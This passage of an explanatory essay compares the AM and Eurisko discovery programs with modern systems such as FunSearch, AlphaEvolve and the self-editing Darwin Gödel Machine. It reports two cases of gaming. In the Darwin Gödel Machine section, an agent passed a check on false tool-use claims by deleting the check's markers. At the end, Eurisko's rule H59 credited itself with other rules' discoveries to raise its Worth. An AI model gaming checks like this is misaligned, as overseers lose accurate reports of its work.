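            (EVERY s (Defn List))))
```

AM kept the new code without analyzing what it meant. It treated the code as defining a concept similar to the old one but more general, created a record for that concept, and might later look for examples. In this case the edit gave a sensible result, a list of lists.

AM's step from equality to Same-size was also a small edit, the deletion of one condition. The usual Lisp test for equality is recursive, meaning it calls itself on a smaller part of the problem. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal to the rest of the other. Without the condition about first items, the test only checks whether both lists run out at the same time, and this comparison of size is the idea behind counting.

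Lenat concluded that AM had really been searching through small Lisp programs, and that many of these happened to define useful mathematical concepts. He gave some of the credit to John McCarthy, who created Lisp, and to Alonzo Church, whose theory of functions had influenced the language. He wrote that AM's success, seen this way, looked "much more like a fluke".

Heuristics had no such natural fit with Lisp. AM's editing operations produced almost no useful rules until Lenat divided the long blocks of code in each rule into much smaller pieces. This improvement is the best evidence for his explanation, although he changed much else about Eurisko during those six years.

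### Why length matters

Longer definitions are much harder to find because there are far more possible expressions to search. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from AM, that a language has 20 basic symbols and a useful concept takes ten symbols to write. There are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, expressions of that length.

Now suppose the program has already found a useful five-symbol chunk of the target and named it. The name counts as one symbol, so the target shrinks to six symbols and the language grows to 21.

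| Vocabulary | Length of target | Possible expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 basic symbols | 10 | About 10 trillion |
| 20 symbols and one useful name | 6 | About 86 million |
| 20 symbols, one useful name and 100 useless ones | 6 | About 3.1 trillion |

Naming one useful chunk makes the search about 120,000 times smaller. Generating that chunk takes comparatively little computation, since there are only 3.2 million five-symbol expressions, but the program also has to identify which of them is worth naming. If it names 100 useless chunks as well, it loses nearly all of the benefit.

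AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. According to Lenat, the old operations for combining and changing them could then no longer maintain a high hit rate. This fits the steep fall that Johnson reported. But Lenat did not publish hit rates for definitions of different lengths, and AM's later concepts were also less like the ones its heuristics suited, so length may have been only part of the problem.

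How much the definitions grew is also slightly puzzling. SetOfSets refers to Set by name instead of repeating the code that tests for a set. If AM had always used names this way, a definition built on advanced concepts could have stayed short. Lenat doesn't explain why this didn't happen, but one likely cause is that AM often chained operations together.

His preferred remedy, apart from help from a human expert, was to change the language so that definitions would be short again. He did not consider this until 1979, three years after he started trying to get a program to write heuristics.

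Eurisko could make some of these changes itself. One rule proposed dividing any slot that had more than three times the average number of entries. In the chip work, devices began to have dozens or even hundreds of entries in their Parts slot. Eurisko replaced that slot with separate ones for gates, wires and several kinds of region, and could then adapt existing heuristics to each new slot. It later proposed dividing the Terminals slot too.

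Lenat considered this one of Eurisko's most important long-term activities, but it happened rarely. It was also a fairly modest change, because Eurisko was sorting parts it already had. AM's step to numbers was more powerful because it let the program ignore everything about a collection except its size.

### Was Lisp really responsible?

Dietterich doubted that Lisp mattered at all. His "pet hypothesis" was that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space dense in interesting mathematics. He thought any other representation would have worked just as well, because AM very rarely edited the code inside a concept, and that even a brute-force search with the same operations should have been feasible.

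His evidence was Weimin Shen's program, which recovered many of AM's arithmetic concepts without changing the internal representation of its starting concepts. AM's own run also partly supports him. For example, its steps from addition to doubling and halving did not require editing the definition of addition.

However, AM reached Same-size by editing code, and all its arithmetic depended on that edit. Dietterich's list of Shen's results begins with addition, so it does not show whether Shen's operations could have led from sets to numbers. The Lisp explanation therefore seems strongest for AM's first big advance and weaker for much of what followed.

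The two explanations have similar implications for the plateau. Whether because of Lisp or the operations, useful concepts were common near AM's starting point and became rarer further away. Dietterich was still testing his hypothesis when he described it, so it was no better established than Lenat's.

### Closure: can a program use what it finds?

Haase thought in 1986 that the Lisp explanation was correct but incomplete. By his count, multiplication was one editing step away from AM's starting concepts, and the operation that finds divisors was only five steps away. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He thought the explanation also had to cover how AM had recognised them as interesting and used them to make further discoveries.

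His answer was closure, the reuse of new concepts as inputs. The useful name in the calculation above makes this reuse possible. A program that cannot build on its own concepts has to start from the basic symbols every time, even if the language suited its first discoveries well.

Most of AM's operations met this requirement. For example, when AM restricted addition to prime numbers, the result was another operation, which AM could restrict again. Canonize, which turned lists into numbers, did not meet the requirement.

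The Same-size test divides all lists into equivalence classes, groups of lists with the same number of items. AM never recorded these classes as concepts. Canonize only produced a standard member of each one, such as (T T T) for lists with three items.

Canonize could recognise only groups that came from simple changes to a list. Once AM had moved on to numbers, the groups worth finding were of a different kind. Canonize had created numbers but could not analyse them, so it was never useful again.

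Haase suggested that a better version might next find modular arithmetic and fractions. It could reach modular arithmetic by grouping numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by, for example, 3, so that 1, 4, 7 and 10 count as the same. Fractions could come from grouping pairs of numbers, so that (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) all stand for one half.

Remainders and fractions were among the main gaps in AM's number theory. That is good circumstantial evidence for closure, although Haase knew what AM had missed when he chose his examples. Closure also explains, more directly than the Lisp explanation does, why AM could advance from sets to numbers but not make another advance of that kind.

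#### How Cyrano tried to repair it

In Haase's program, Cyrano, every new concept was either a type or a mapping between types. A type was a class of objects, and Cyrano arranged types in a hierarchy by which ones included others. For any relation, such as "has the same size as", it could take an object and create the type of everything related to it. Given a list with five items, for instance, it would create the type of all lists with five items.

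This version of Canonize recorded the groups themselves. Because the groups were ordinary types, Cyrano could in principle examine them, combine them and sort them into further groups. It could also carry operations over to the new types. For example, joining a list of two items to a list of three always gives a list of five, so joining became addition automatically.

Cyrano also needed to avoid creating useless types. It tried each grouping on a random sample and compared the size of the groups with the size of the whole sample. If the groups were so large that they overlapped heavily, Cyrano discarded them because they did little to distinguish one object from another.

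Haase's first prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. He then rebuilt the program around closure. By 1987 this version had not reached modular arithmetic or fractions, which would have been the most convincing test. Haase completed his doctoral thesis, *Invention and exploration in discovery*, at MIT in 1990.

Haase did not expect closure to be enough by itself. He thought a program's search would become less effective as its vocabulary grew, for much the same reason that 100 useless names spoil the search in the calculation. He expected that the program would eventually have to revise its own heuristics too, as Lenat had wanted.

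### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Modern discovery systems can replace AM's blind edits with a language model. AM could swap Set for List, but it had no information about which swaps tend to make sense. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of code and mathematics, so it can rewrite 50 lines together with a reasonable chance of working. It still makes many bad suggestions, but far fewer meaningless ones.

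Google DeepMind published an influential early example, FunSearch, in December 2023. DeepMind applied it to problems that included finding the largest possible cap set. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, in a grid where each coordinate can be 0, 1 or 2 and lines can wrap around the edges.

FunSearch worked as follows:

1. Researchers wrote a program that built a cap set one point at a time, but left FunSearch to improve the function that decided which points to try first. They also wrote an evaluator that measured the finished set.
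2. FunSearch selected a few high-scoring versions of the function from its database and put them in a prompt, in order of score.
3. A language model wrote a new version.
4. The evaluator ran it. FunSearch discarded versions that failed and stored the others with their scores.
5. The process repeated, with several separate populations of programs so that one early success didn't take over the whole search.

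FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points in eight dimensions, while the best previously known had 496. Listing those points would take 4,096 digits, but a fairly short function could generate them. Lenat's point about brevity applies here too, since FunSearch searched for a short program that built the set and favoured shorter programs among those with similar results.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used the same basic loop but could change much larger programs in many programming languages. A person provides a problem description, an initial program and an evaluator. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve then samples earlier programs and prompts, a language model proposes changes, and the system compiles and scores the new code, returning only the best correct programs to the database. It also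 keeps some variety, for example in program length and complexity.

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes other new constructions from the same system.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the computing systems behind its AI. It reported these gains:

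- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- AlphaEvolve made an important piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.
- It made another piece of code, which language models use to relate different parts of a text, up to 32.5% faster.
- It found a simpler version of a circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

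Eurisko's attempts to change its control procedure only led to bugs. AlphaEvolve, which used Gemini models as its generators, cut the training time of their successors by 1%. That gain is small, and faster training does not by itself make the next model better at finding improvements.

The approach does not depend on Google's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

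People still do a lot of work on the representation, however. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints and refining their goals before it reliably moved toward valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can write almost any program, but its results depend on what its users ask it to improve.

### Plateaus without long definitions

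These systems plateau, at least within a single run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs covered 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming, used five language models, and lasted 100 rounds each.

Runs typically made a large improvement, then little or no progress. In the median run, the best program was only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most of the other rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to that program.

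The programs did not grow much longer as they stalled, though they should have if AM's problem had returned. The best mathematics programs ended up only about 1.3 times as long as the starting programs, and the competitive programming ones hardly grew at all. Code length therefore can't explain much of the stall.

Repetition looks like a more serious problem. The models could express new approaches, but about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. They also mostly adjusted numbers, although structural changes and more efficient code were more likely to improve the score.

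These results show that a system can stop improving while its programs are still short enough to edit easily. They don't show how soon a stronger system would stall, because a hundred rounds is a short run and the models were much weaker than the best ones available by the end of 2026.

### A new construction in the Unique Games proof

A harder test is whether an AI system can invent a concept that experts in the field did not have. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science that Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

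The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of values and rules connect many pairs of variables. The rules are "unique" because the value of one variable determines the value of the other. It is easy to check whether a solution satisfies every rule. The difficult case is a puzzle that may be almost solvable.

Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles in which every solution satisfies at most a tiny fraction of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the conjecture is true, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard for many optimization problems.

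Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This makes it hard to argue that language models can only rearrange concepts that people have already named. By contrast, AM's definition of numbers was new to AM, but mathematicians already had the concept.

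The new construction may still have used many familiar parts. Moshkovitz found the text unclear and noticed that it mentioned much earlier work without explaining its role. Human researchers were also making progress on the problem. Three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

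A program had checked a formal version of the proof, but Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human yet understood it. That may slow down people who want to use the construction, but a model may still be able to use it by working from the formal version.

### What would exhaustion look like now?

A system that can write any code or text can still run out of ideas. AM used Lisp, a general programming language that could already express any program a modern computer can run. AM plateaued because useful definitions became too rare among the ones it was likely to try.

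A language model could also exhaust its representation in practice, meaning that valuable ideas remain but the model almost never produces them, even with many more attempts. This would be harder to detect than an empty agenda, because the model can always produce more text.

A problem can also run out of room for improvement. Matrix multiplication is an unusually clear example. The number of steps the best possible method needs to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^ω. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method reduced this to about 2.81.

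OpenAI proved in October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4. Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4. No system can therefore find a smaller exponent, however good its language is. A system could still find methods that are faster in practice for grids of a particular size, as AlphaEvolve did.

Most fields have no such proof, so researchers would need to experiment on a stalled system. They could give it a new concept or tool and see whether progress resumes. AM became productive again for one level when Lenat added simple geometry, and Li and colleagues' equation-finding system improved sharply when it gained tools for new families of equations. If a stalled system made similar progress on its original problem, that would suggest its vocabulary had been the obstacle.

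Another option is to replace the language model and keep everything else the same. Pelleriti and colleagues built software that can return to a saved point in a run and repeat the request with the same model or a different one. If the new model soon finds an improvement, better solutions were still available when the run stalled. If several strong models all fail, the cause is less clear, because they may have learned similar habits from similar training data.

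Closure also still matters. Within a run, AlphaEvolve can build on its earlier programs because it puts them back into the prompt. But the run doesn't change the model's weights, so a useful new concept won't carry over to later runs unless someone stores it where the model can retrieve it or includes it in later training.

For AI mathematics, researchers could check whether later proofs use constructions that AI systems invented in earlier ones. OpenAI's November result on matrix multiplication exactly matches the limit it had proved seven weeks before, but that match alone does not show that the second proof used a new concept from the first. It would be stronger evidence of closure if proofs of other results routinely used the construction from the Unique Games proof.

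## Did the programs run out of good heuristics?

Lenat first explained AM's plateau by saying that its heuristics suited sets and that it could not write new ones for numbers. If this is right, heuristics should become less useful away from the cases they came from, and a program that writes good new ones should be able to keep making discoveries. Lenat's experiments offer evidence on both predictions, and recent AI systems that edit their own code provide a harder test of the second.

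### Why a good rule stops working

In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) argued that hindsight can guide future action because the world is fairly continuous. If an action worked in one situation, it will probably work in similar situations, and similar actions will probably work too. He imagined a function, appropriateness(action, situation), that changes gradually as either input changes and is itself stable over time. Lenat knew that no such function exists, but he thought it was often useful to act as if it did.

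The same assumption implies that every heuristic has a limited range. One of his examples is the rule of drawing a diagram to judge whether a mathematical conjecture is true. This works very well in geometry. In real analysis, the study of functions and limits, it often misleads people, because they tend to draw smooth curves and the conjecture may fail only for jagged ones. Going through a list of standard counterexamples works better there. In logic there is little to draw, so the diagram rule just wastes some time.

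A graph of the rule's value across subjects would peak at geometry, dip below zero on either side, and return to zero further out, where the rule no longer applies. Lenat drew such graphs only as a metaphor, since nobody knew how to measure the axes.

The dips are a bigger problem than the flat parts, because a rule that still applies but is misleading can waste a lot of time, while one that never applies does little harm. AM had a rule to generalize any test that rarely came out true, which had led it from equality to numbers. Lenat considered the same rule worse than useless in number theory. He did not explain why, but one likely reason is that many interesting properties of numbers, such as being a perfect square, are rare.

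AM quickly moved beyond the concepts its specific rules covered. It had defined prime pairs using primes, primes using divisors, divisors using multiplication, multiplication using addition, and addition using set union. Of these, only set union had specific rules attached. By this stage, AM was defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

### What was one more rule worth?

The 1982 paper also details the fall in AM's hit rate that Johnson reported. Lenat judged 125 of AM's first 200 new concepts acceptable (62.5%), but only 29 of the next 300.

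These figures are rough. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lenat says about half of the first 200 concepts were reasonable. He also counted a concept as acceptable only if mathematicians already had a name for it and AM had found something nontrivial about it. This standard could exaggerate the decline, because a good concept that was new to mathematics would count as a failure. But the drop is so large that it probably reflects a real change.

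Lenat then wrote a new rule based on AM's experience and ran the later part again. The rule was to avoid conjectures linking primes with addition, since they had all proved useless. In a second experiment, he replaced it with a more general rule that favoured conjectures linking a concept to the operations used to define it.

| Rule added by hand | Useful concepts | Poor concepts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
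| None | 29 | 271 | 9.7% |
| Avoid conjectures linking primes and addition | 29 | 260 | 10.0% |
| Favour conjectures linking a concept to its defining operations | 27 | 220 | 10.9% |

Lenat concluded that a few tens of new heuristics would have kept the hit rate at its original level, but the experiment does not really support this. Both rules removed poor concepts without producing any additional good ones. With 29 good concepts, AM could have reached a hit rate of 62.5% only by avoiding about 254 of the 271 poor ones. It would have been much more efficient but still had only 29 new concepts to build on. AM also needed rules that suggested better candidates, and Lenat did not report adding any for numbers.

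Rules that remove candidates can also remove valuable ones. The rule about primes and addition would have steered AM away from Goldbach's conjecture, which is about sums of primes.

Lenat came closer to a proper test in geometry. He had written in his thesis that AM was "almost as productive" there as in its original domain. The 1982 paper says that AM soon began to thrash in geometry too, and that adding geometry heuristics delayed this. Both accounts could be true if AM did well at first. The delay is the most direct evidence that better heuristics would have helped, but Lenat did not say how long it lasted or which heuristics he added.

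### Heuristics that edit heuristics

After Lenat split Eurisko's rules into small slots, its heuristics could edit each other and produce useful new ones, but they produced no powerful ones for mathematics.

Lenat described one case in which Eurisko learned from a bad edit to a rule called H12. To check whether a rule applied, Eurisko first ran a quick test in a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant and then a slower, more accurate one.

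1. H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic proposed generalizing it.
2. The quick test joined its conditions with AND. Eurisko changed this to OR, so the new version of the rule needed only one of the conditions to hold.
3. The new version passed the quick test much more often. But it passed the slower test no more often than before, and the quick test took just as long to run, so the change only created extra work.
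4. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in an If slot. Another said never to generalize the quick test, and a third said never to change the main connective (such as AND) in any slot.
5. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each one only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it did. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

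In this case, Eurisko turned hindsight into a heuristic, which AM could not do. But the heuristic was a prohibition about editing rules, not about any outside subject.

The 1982 paper describes a similar case involving a different rule, one for trying more specialized versions of anything that is only occasionally useful. The rule was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself. Lenat then restarted the program with four of the heuristics it had written in the first run, including a ban on replacing AND.

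| Specialized versions of the rule | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Really the same as the original | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often, with the same effect | 180 | 9 |
| So narrow that they would never apply | 107 | 20 |
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |

The second run took 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34, and the share of potentially useful rules rose from under 1% to about 5%. Eurisko had written the rules that produced this improvement in method. But each run produced only two potentially useful rules, so the gain came from avoiding bad candidates, as it had with the rules Lenat added to AM. Only further rules written by hand could remove the four harmful rules.

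Lenat found a more general reason why specializing rules was so unproductive. When he, Simon and Bledsoe condensed AM's heuristics, they saw that most of the specific rules were no more powerful than the general ones above them. He compared them to a rule to smack a projector when it malfunctions, which adds nothing to the rule to smack any malfunctioning device. A rule to smack a particular model on its right side might be useful, but only because it contains a fact about where the motor is.

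Lenat called this a severe blow to anyone hoping to produce new heuristics by specialization, and came to prefer analogy. This also suggests that a program can't get good specific rules just by rearranging its general ones, but has to learn something about the new field.

### Eurisko's edits to its own code

Eurisko could also examine and change parts of its own Lisp code. Lisp has two common tests for equality. EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ, which is faster, checks whether they are the same object in memory.

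Eurisko started with no information about how the tests EQ and EQUAL were related. It tried both on examples and correctly conjectured that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL. One of its general heuristics was to replace a function with a faster one that could often do the same job, so it began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code.

This occasionally made the program faster. More often it caused a bug, because two separate lists with the same contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ. Eurisko also tried the opposite replacement, which was usually useless. It got similar results with two functions for joining lists, one of which is faster but alters the original list. It then defined a category of functions that are fast but dangerous, which Lenat thought was a useful concept for Lisp programmers.

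Eurisko's rewrites of its control procedure constantly had bugs, which Lenat blamed on the program's "inadequate mastery of programming" and of models of learning. He compared a large program to a living thing, with thousands of parts so dependent on each other that almost any random change does damage.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models are much better programmers than Eurisko was, so they are a fairer test of whether a system can improve by editing itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks instead.

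The first agent consisted of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeated the following steps:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent examined records of its own attempts at the tasks and proposed a new feature for itself.
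3. The parent edited its own code to add the feature, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the best agents on one benchmark went on to a total of 200.
5. The system added every agent that could still edit code to the archive, even if its score was poor.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real Python software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run with Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to choose it, so part of its apparent gain on those tasks was luck or specific to them.

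The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace short passages, whereas the first agent could only view or replace whole files. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one. These are sensible features, but programmers had already built similar ones into other coding agents.

Keeping weak agents in the archive was important. Twice during the SWE-bench run, an edit made an agent worse than its parent, but further edits to the weaker agent led to an agent that beat all its ancestors. When the researchers kept only the latest version, one bad edit made later improvements harder.

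The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its performance by rewriting substantial parts of its own working code, which Eurisko could not do. But it could not change the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive, which is the closest counterpart to the control code that Eurisko kept breaking. The experiment therefore did not test whether a language model could improve that procedure.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have run a tool. One agent scored well by removing the markers the check relied on, without solving the problem.

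### Do the improvements carry over?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the improved agents with different language models and on the benchmark they had not used during development. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | First agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, original model | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
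| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The gains carried over in every case, but not equally. The agent developed on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker. SWE-bench tasks may require changes to several files, while most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file from scratch. Perhaps training on Polyglot did little to favor the development of tools needed for SWE-bench.

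These tests show that the system had produced better coding agents, but not that it had become better at producing improvements in other fields. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the original system relied on a fixed, hand-written procedure, designed for coding, to suggest what an agent should change. When they used the system to predict which research papers a conference would accept and to design reward functions for training simulated robots, its median test score was zero on both tasks.

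After the researchers rewrote the procedure by hand for the two new tasks, the scores rose to 0.59 and 0.348. Eurisko had needed similar human preparation for each new field.

The researchers' new system, DGM-Hyperagents, could also edit the improvement procedure. It scored 0.71 on the papers and 0.372 on the robots without customization. These scores were not statistically significantly different from those of the hand-customized version, so the system roughly matched the researchers' adjustments. The gain on the papers looks larger than it was because the first agent scored zero there for failing to give its answers in the required format.

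The researchers also tested whether a better improvement procedure would help in a new field. They took procedures developed on tasks involving papers and robots and, without letting them change further, gave each one 50 attempts to produce an agent that could grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Procedures from the hand-customized original system achieved almost nothing, while those from DGM-Hyperagents produced large gains. Nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure rather than the old agent's code for doing its task.

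DGM-Hyperagents had learned to keep a lasting memory and to track the performance of earlier versions. These methods are useful in almost any field, which may be why they transferred well. Their transfer is better evidence of a general improvement in method than anything in Eurisko's record, because the researchers had a controlled comparison. But judging papers and grading mathematics are fairly similar tasks, so a more distant field would be a stronger test of Lenat's claim that rules lose value as the situation changes.

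### Do the gains flatten out?

In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues let the original agent make all the edits, so improvements to the agents never improved the editor. This version made progress in the early rounds, then quickly tapered off. The full system made more progress, which fits Lenat's view that a fixed method gradually runs out of useful things to find.

It is less clear how long the full system could continue. Zhang and colleagues described this as an open question, and 80 rounds is a short run. Pelleriti and colleagues found that similar searches without self-editing agents usually stalled within 100 rounds.

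DGM-Hyperagents can edit more of itself than the original system could, but it did not improve faster at coding. Over the same number of rounds, its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the original system's. If better methods led quickly to even better ones, it should have improved more. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

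Other successors have changed how the search chooses which agents to develop. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This makes sense because an agent can be good at programming tasks but bad at improving itself, or the reverse.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) also lists higher scores for two later systems, 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. These scores can't be read as a continuation of the original system's progress, because the later systems used different language models. Changing the model alone had raised the score of the original system's best agent from 50% to 59.5%. With only 60 tasks, chance could also easily shift a score by six points.

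A system may eventually stop learning anything useful from a fixed set of tasks. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that develops agents and their evaluators together, such as agents that write papers and agents that review them. In its cost estimates, testing agents accounts for about 80% of the search cost and creating them for 20%. Improving how agents write code would therefore reduce only a small part of the cost, unless it also meant that fewer agents needed testing.

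#### Did the language model itself improve?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and DGM-Hyperagents both kept their language model's weights fixed and changed only the surrounding code, including the tools, instructions and memory. This code can contain useful heuristics, but most of the system's knowledge of programming is in the weights. If the model never generates ideas for a certain kind of improvement, better tools may not help.

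The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes agents that could rewrite the code for training their own models, but leaves building them for future work because training is expensive.

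## Did the programs fail to judge their own results?

Better representations and heuristics give a discovery system better candidates, but the system still has to recognise the good ones. Its evaluator can fail in three ways. It may measure the wrong thing, it may leave out part of the world that the results are meant to apply to, or the search may find a way to score well without doing anything useful. AM and Eurisko had all three problems. Proof checkers have since removed much of the difficulty in mathematics, but it remains serious wherever nobody can check an answer exactly.

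### How AM measured interest

AM could not prove anything, so it tested its conjectures on examples, which can mislead. In a case not taken from AM, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A program that checked only the first 30 cases would accept the false conjecture that the formula always gives a prime.

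AM also had to decide which concepts and conjectures deserved more of its time. Truth is not much help here, because most true statements about numbers are dull. Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compared how AM and four later programs made this decision. AM had 43 rules for rating how interesting a concept was, including rules like these:

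- A concept is more interesting if AM has reached it in more than one way.
- A concept is dull if AM has tried several times to find examples and found only a few.
- A concept is interesting if all its examples pass a test that few things pass.
- An operation that chains two others together is interesting if it has an interesting property that neither of the others has.

Thirty-three of the 43 rules were less direct and passed on interest from somewhere else, for example by rating a concept highly because it was closely related to a very interesting one. The user could start this process by naming a concept. AM invented only about 170 concepts in a run, so Colton and colleagues think the user's choices strongly shaped the results. If Lenat named division, for instance, AM became much more likely to study the number of divisors and then primes.

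That would be a larger contribution than Lenat acknowledged when he described AM's runs as mostly unguided. But the survey relies on his published rules and includes no new runs to measure the effect.

The later programs included Graffiti, HR and GT, a graph-theory program that Susan Epstein wrote in the 1980s. Colton and colleagues found six general measures of interest across the five programs.

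| Measure | How one program used it |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | AM could save a conjecture from a counterexample by changing "all primes are odd" to "all primes except 2 are odd" |
| Novelty | Graffiti kept an inequality only if it was stronger than every earlier one for at least one graph |
| Surprise | HR favoured concepts that appeared in surprising conjectures, such as a claim that two very different definitions are equivalent |
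| Applicability | GT discarded a concept if a serious search still found few examples |
| Simplicity | HR preferred concepts that took few steps to build |
| Usefulness for a set task | Graffiti could limit its conjectures to a concept that the user had chosen |

A program can calculate all of these quickly, but none of them measures mathematical importance. They can also conflict. The only even prime number is 2, so one program might drop the concept of even primes for lack of examples, while another might rate it highly because it leads to a theorem.

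Lenat noted in his thesis that people can judge whether a new concept is worthwhile only in hindsight. Colton and colleagues suggest that Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, could easily have ended up in a textbook appendix if it had not been so hard to prove.

Researchers are still working on AM's problem. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues built Fermat, an environment where a program can define concepts and prove theorems. They used it to study how a system could learn to score interestingness automatically.

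### Would a better evaluator have saved AM?

The survey has some evidence on whether AM's lack of proofs held it back. GT could prove some of its own conjectures, for example that a graph is a tree exactly when it is connected and has no loops. A 1993 geometry program by Bagai and colleagues proved that certain diagrams are impossible to draw. Yet Colton and colleagues list no new mathematics from either program.

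By contrast, Graffiti and HR contributed new mathematics, even though Graffiti relied on people for its proofs. Five very different programs are a small sample, but they suggest that the ability to prove theorems was neither necessary nor sufficient for finding something new.

Lenat's experiments suggest that AM's ratings were not its main problem either. When a person steered it toward known results, AM reached them only two or three times faster. By the time it reached Goldbach's conjecture, AM was giving its remaining tasks low ratings. Those ratings seem to have been right, although AM undervalued the conjecture itself.

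The steering experiment measured only how quickly AM reached results that Lenat already knew about, but an expert might also have led the program somewhere new. Poor judgement can also do gradual damage, because every useless concept a program keeps makes its later searches larger. Still, the evaluator looks like a secondary cause of AM's plateau, because even a perfect one could not have chosen good candidates that AM never generated.

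### What a simulator leaves out

As Lenat pointed out, a program that experiments only inside a Newtonian simulator can never arrive at Einstein's laws. For example, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun gradually moves around the Sun. It moves about 43 arcseconds (roughly 0.012 degrees) per century more than Newton's theory predicts, even when the prediction includes the pull of the other planets. Einstein's theory explains the difference. A Newtonian simulator wouldn't produce this extra movement, so Einstein's theory, though more accurate, wouldn't quite match the simulator's results.

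One remedy is to run experiments in the real world, as the robot scientist Adam did with yeast, but this is usually slower and more expensive. Another is to ask a person. Lenat considered connecting a discovery program to a human expert by teletype, but thought this was never quite as good as representing the whole field inside the machine. He gave exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, as an example of a field that was almost completely unexplored but where the experiments couldn't be run.

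A simulator's omissions matter only if the results have to work somewhere else. The Traveller tournament used the same rules as Eurisko's simulator, so the loopholes Eurisko found were legitimate ways to win, though they would have been little use to a real navy. Computer code is an especially convenient subject because it doesn't have to be simulated. When AlphaEvolve tries to speed up a program, its evaluator can run that program.

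### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1000. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what the rule was doing so well. He monitored it carefully and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded rules for good discoveries, so H59's Worth rose even though it had discovered nothing.

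This could affect the search as well as the records. When Eurisko chose which rules to run, it preferred those with a higher Worth, other things being equal. A rule like H59 could therefore take computing time away from useful rules.

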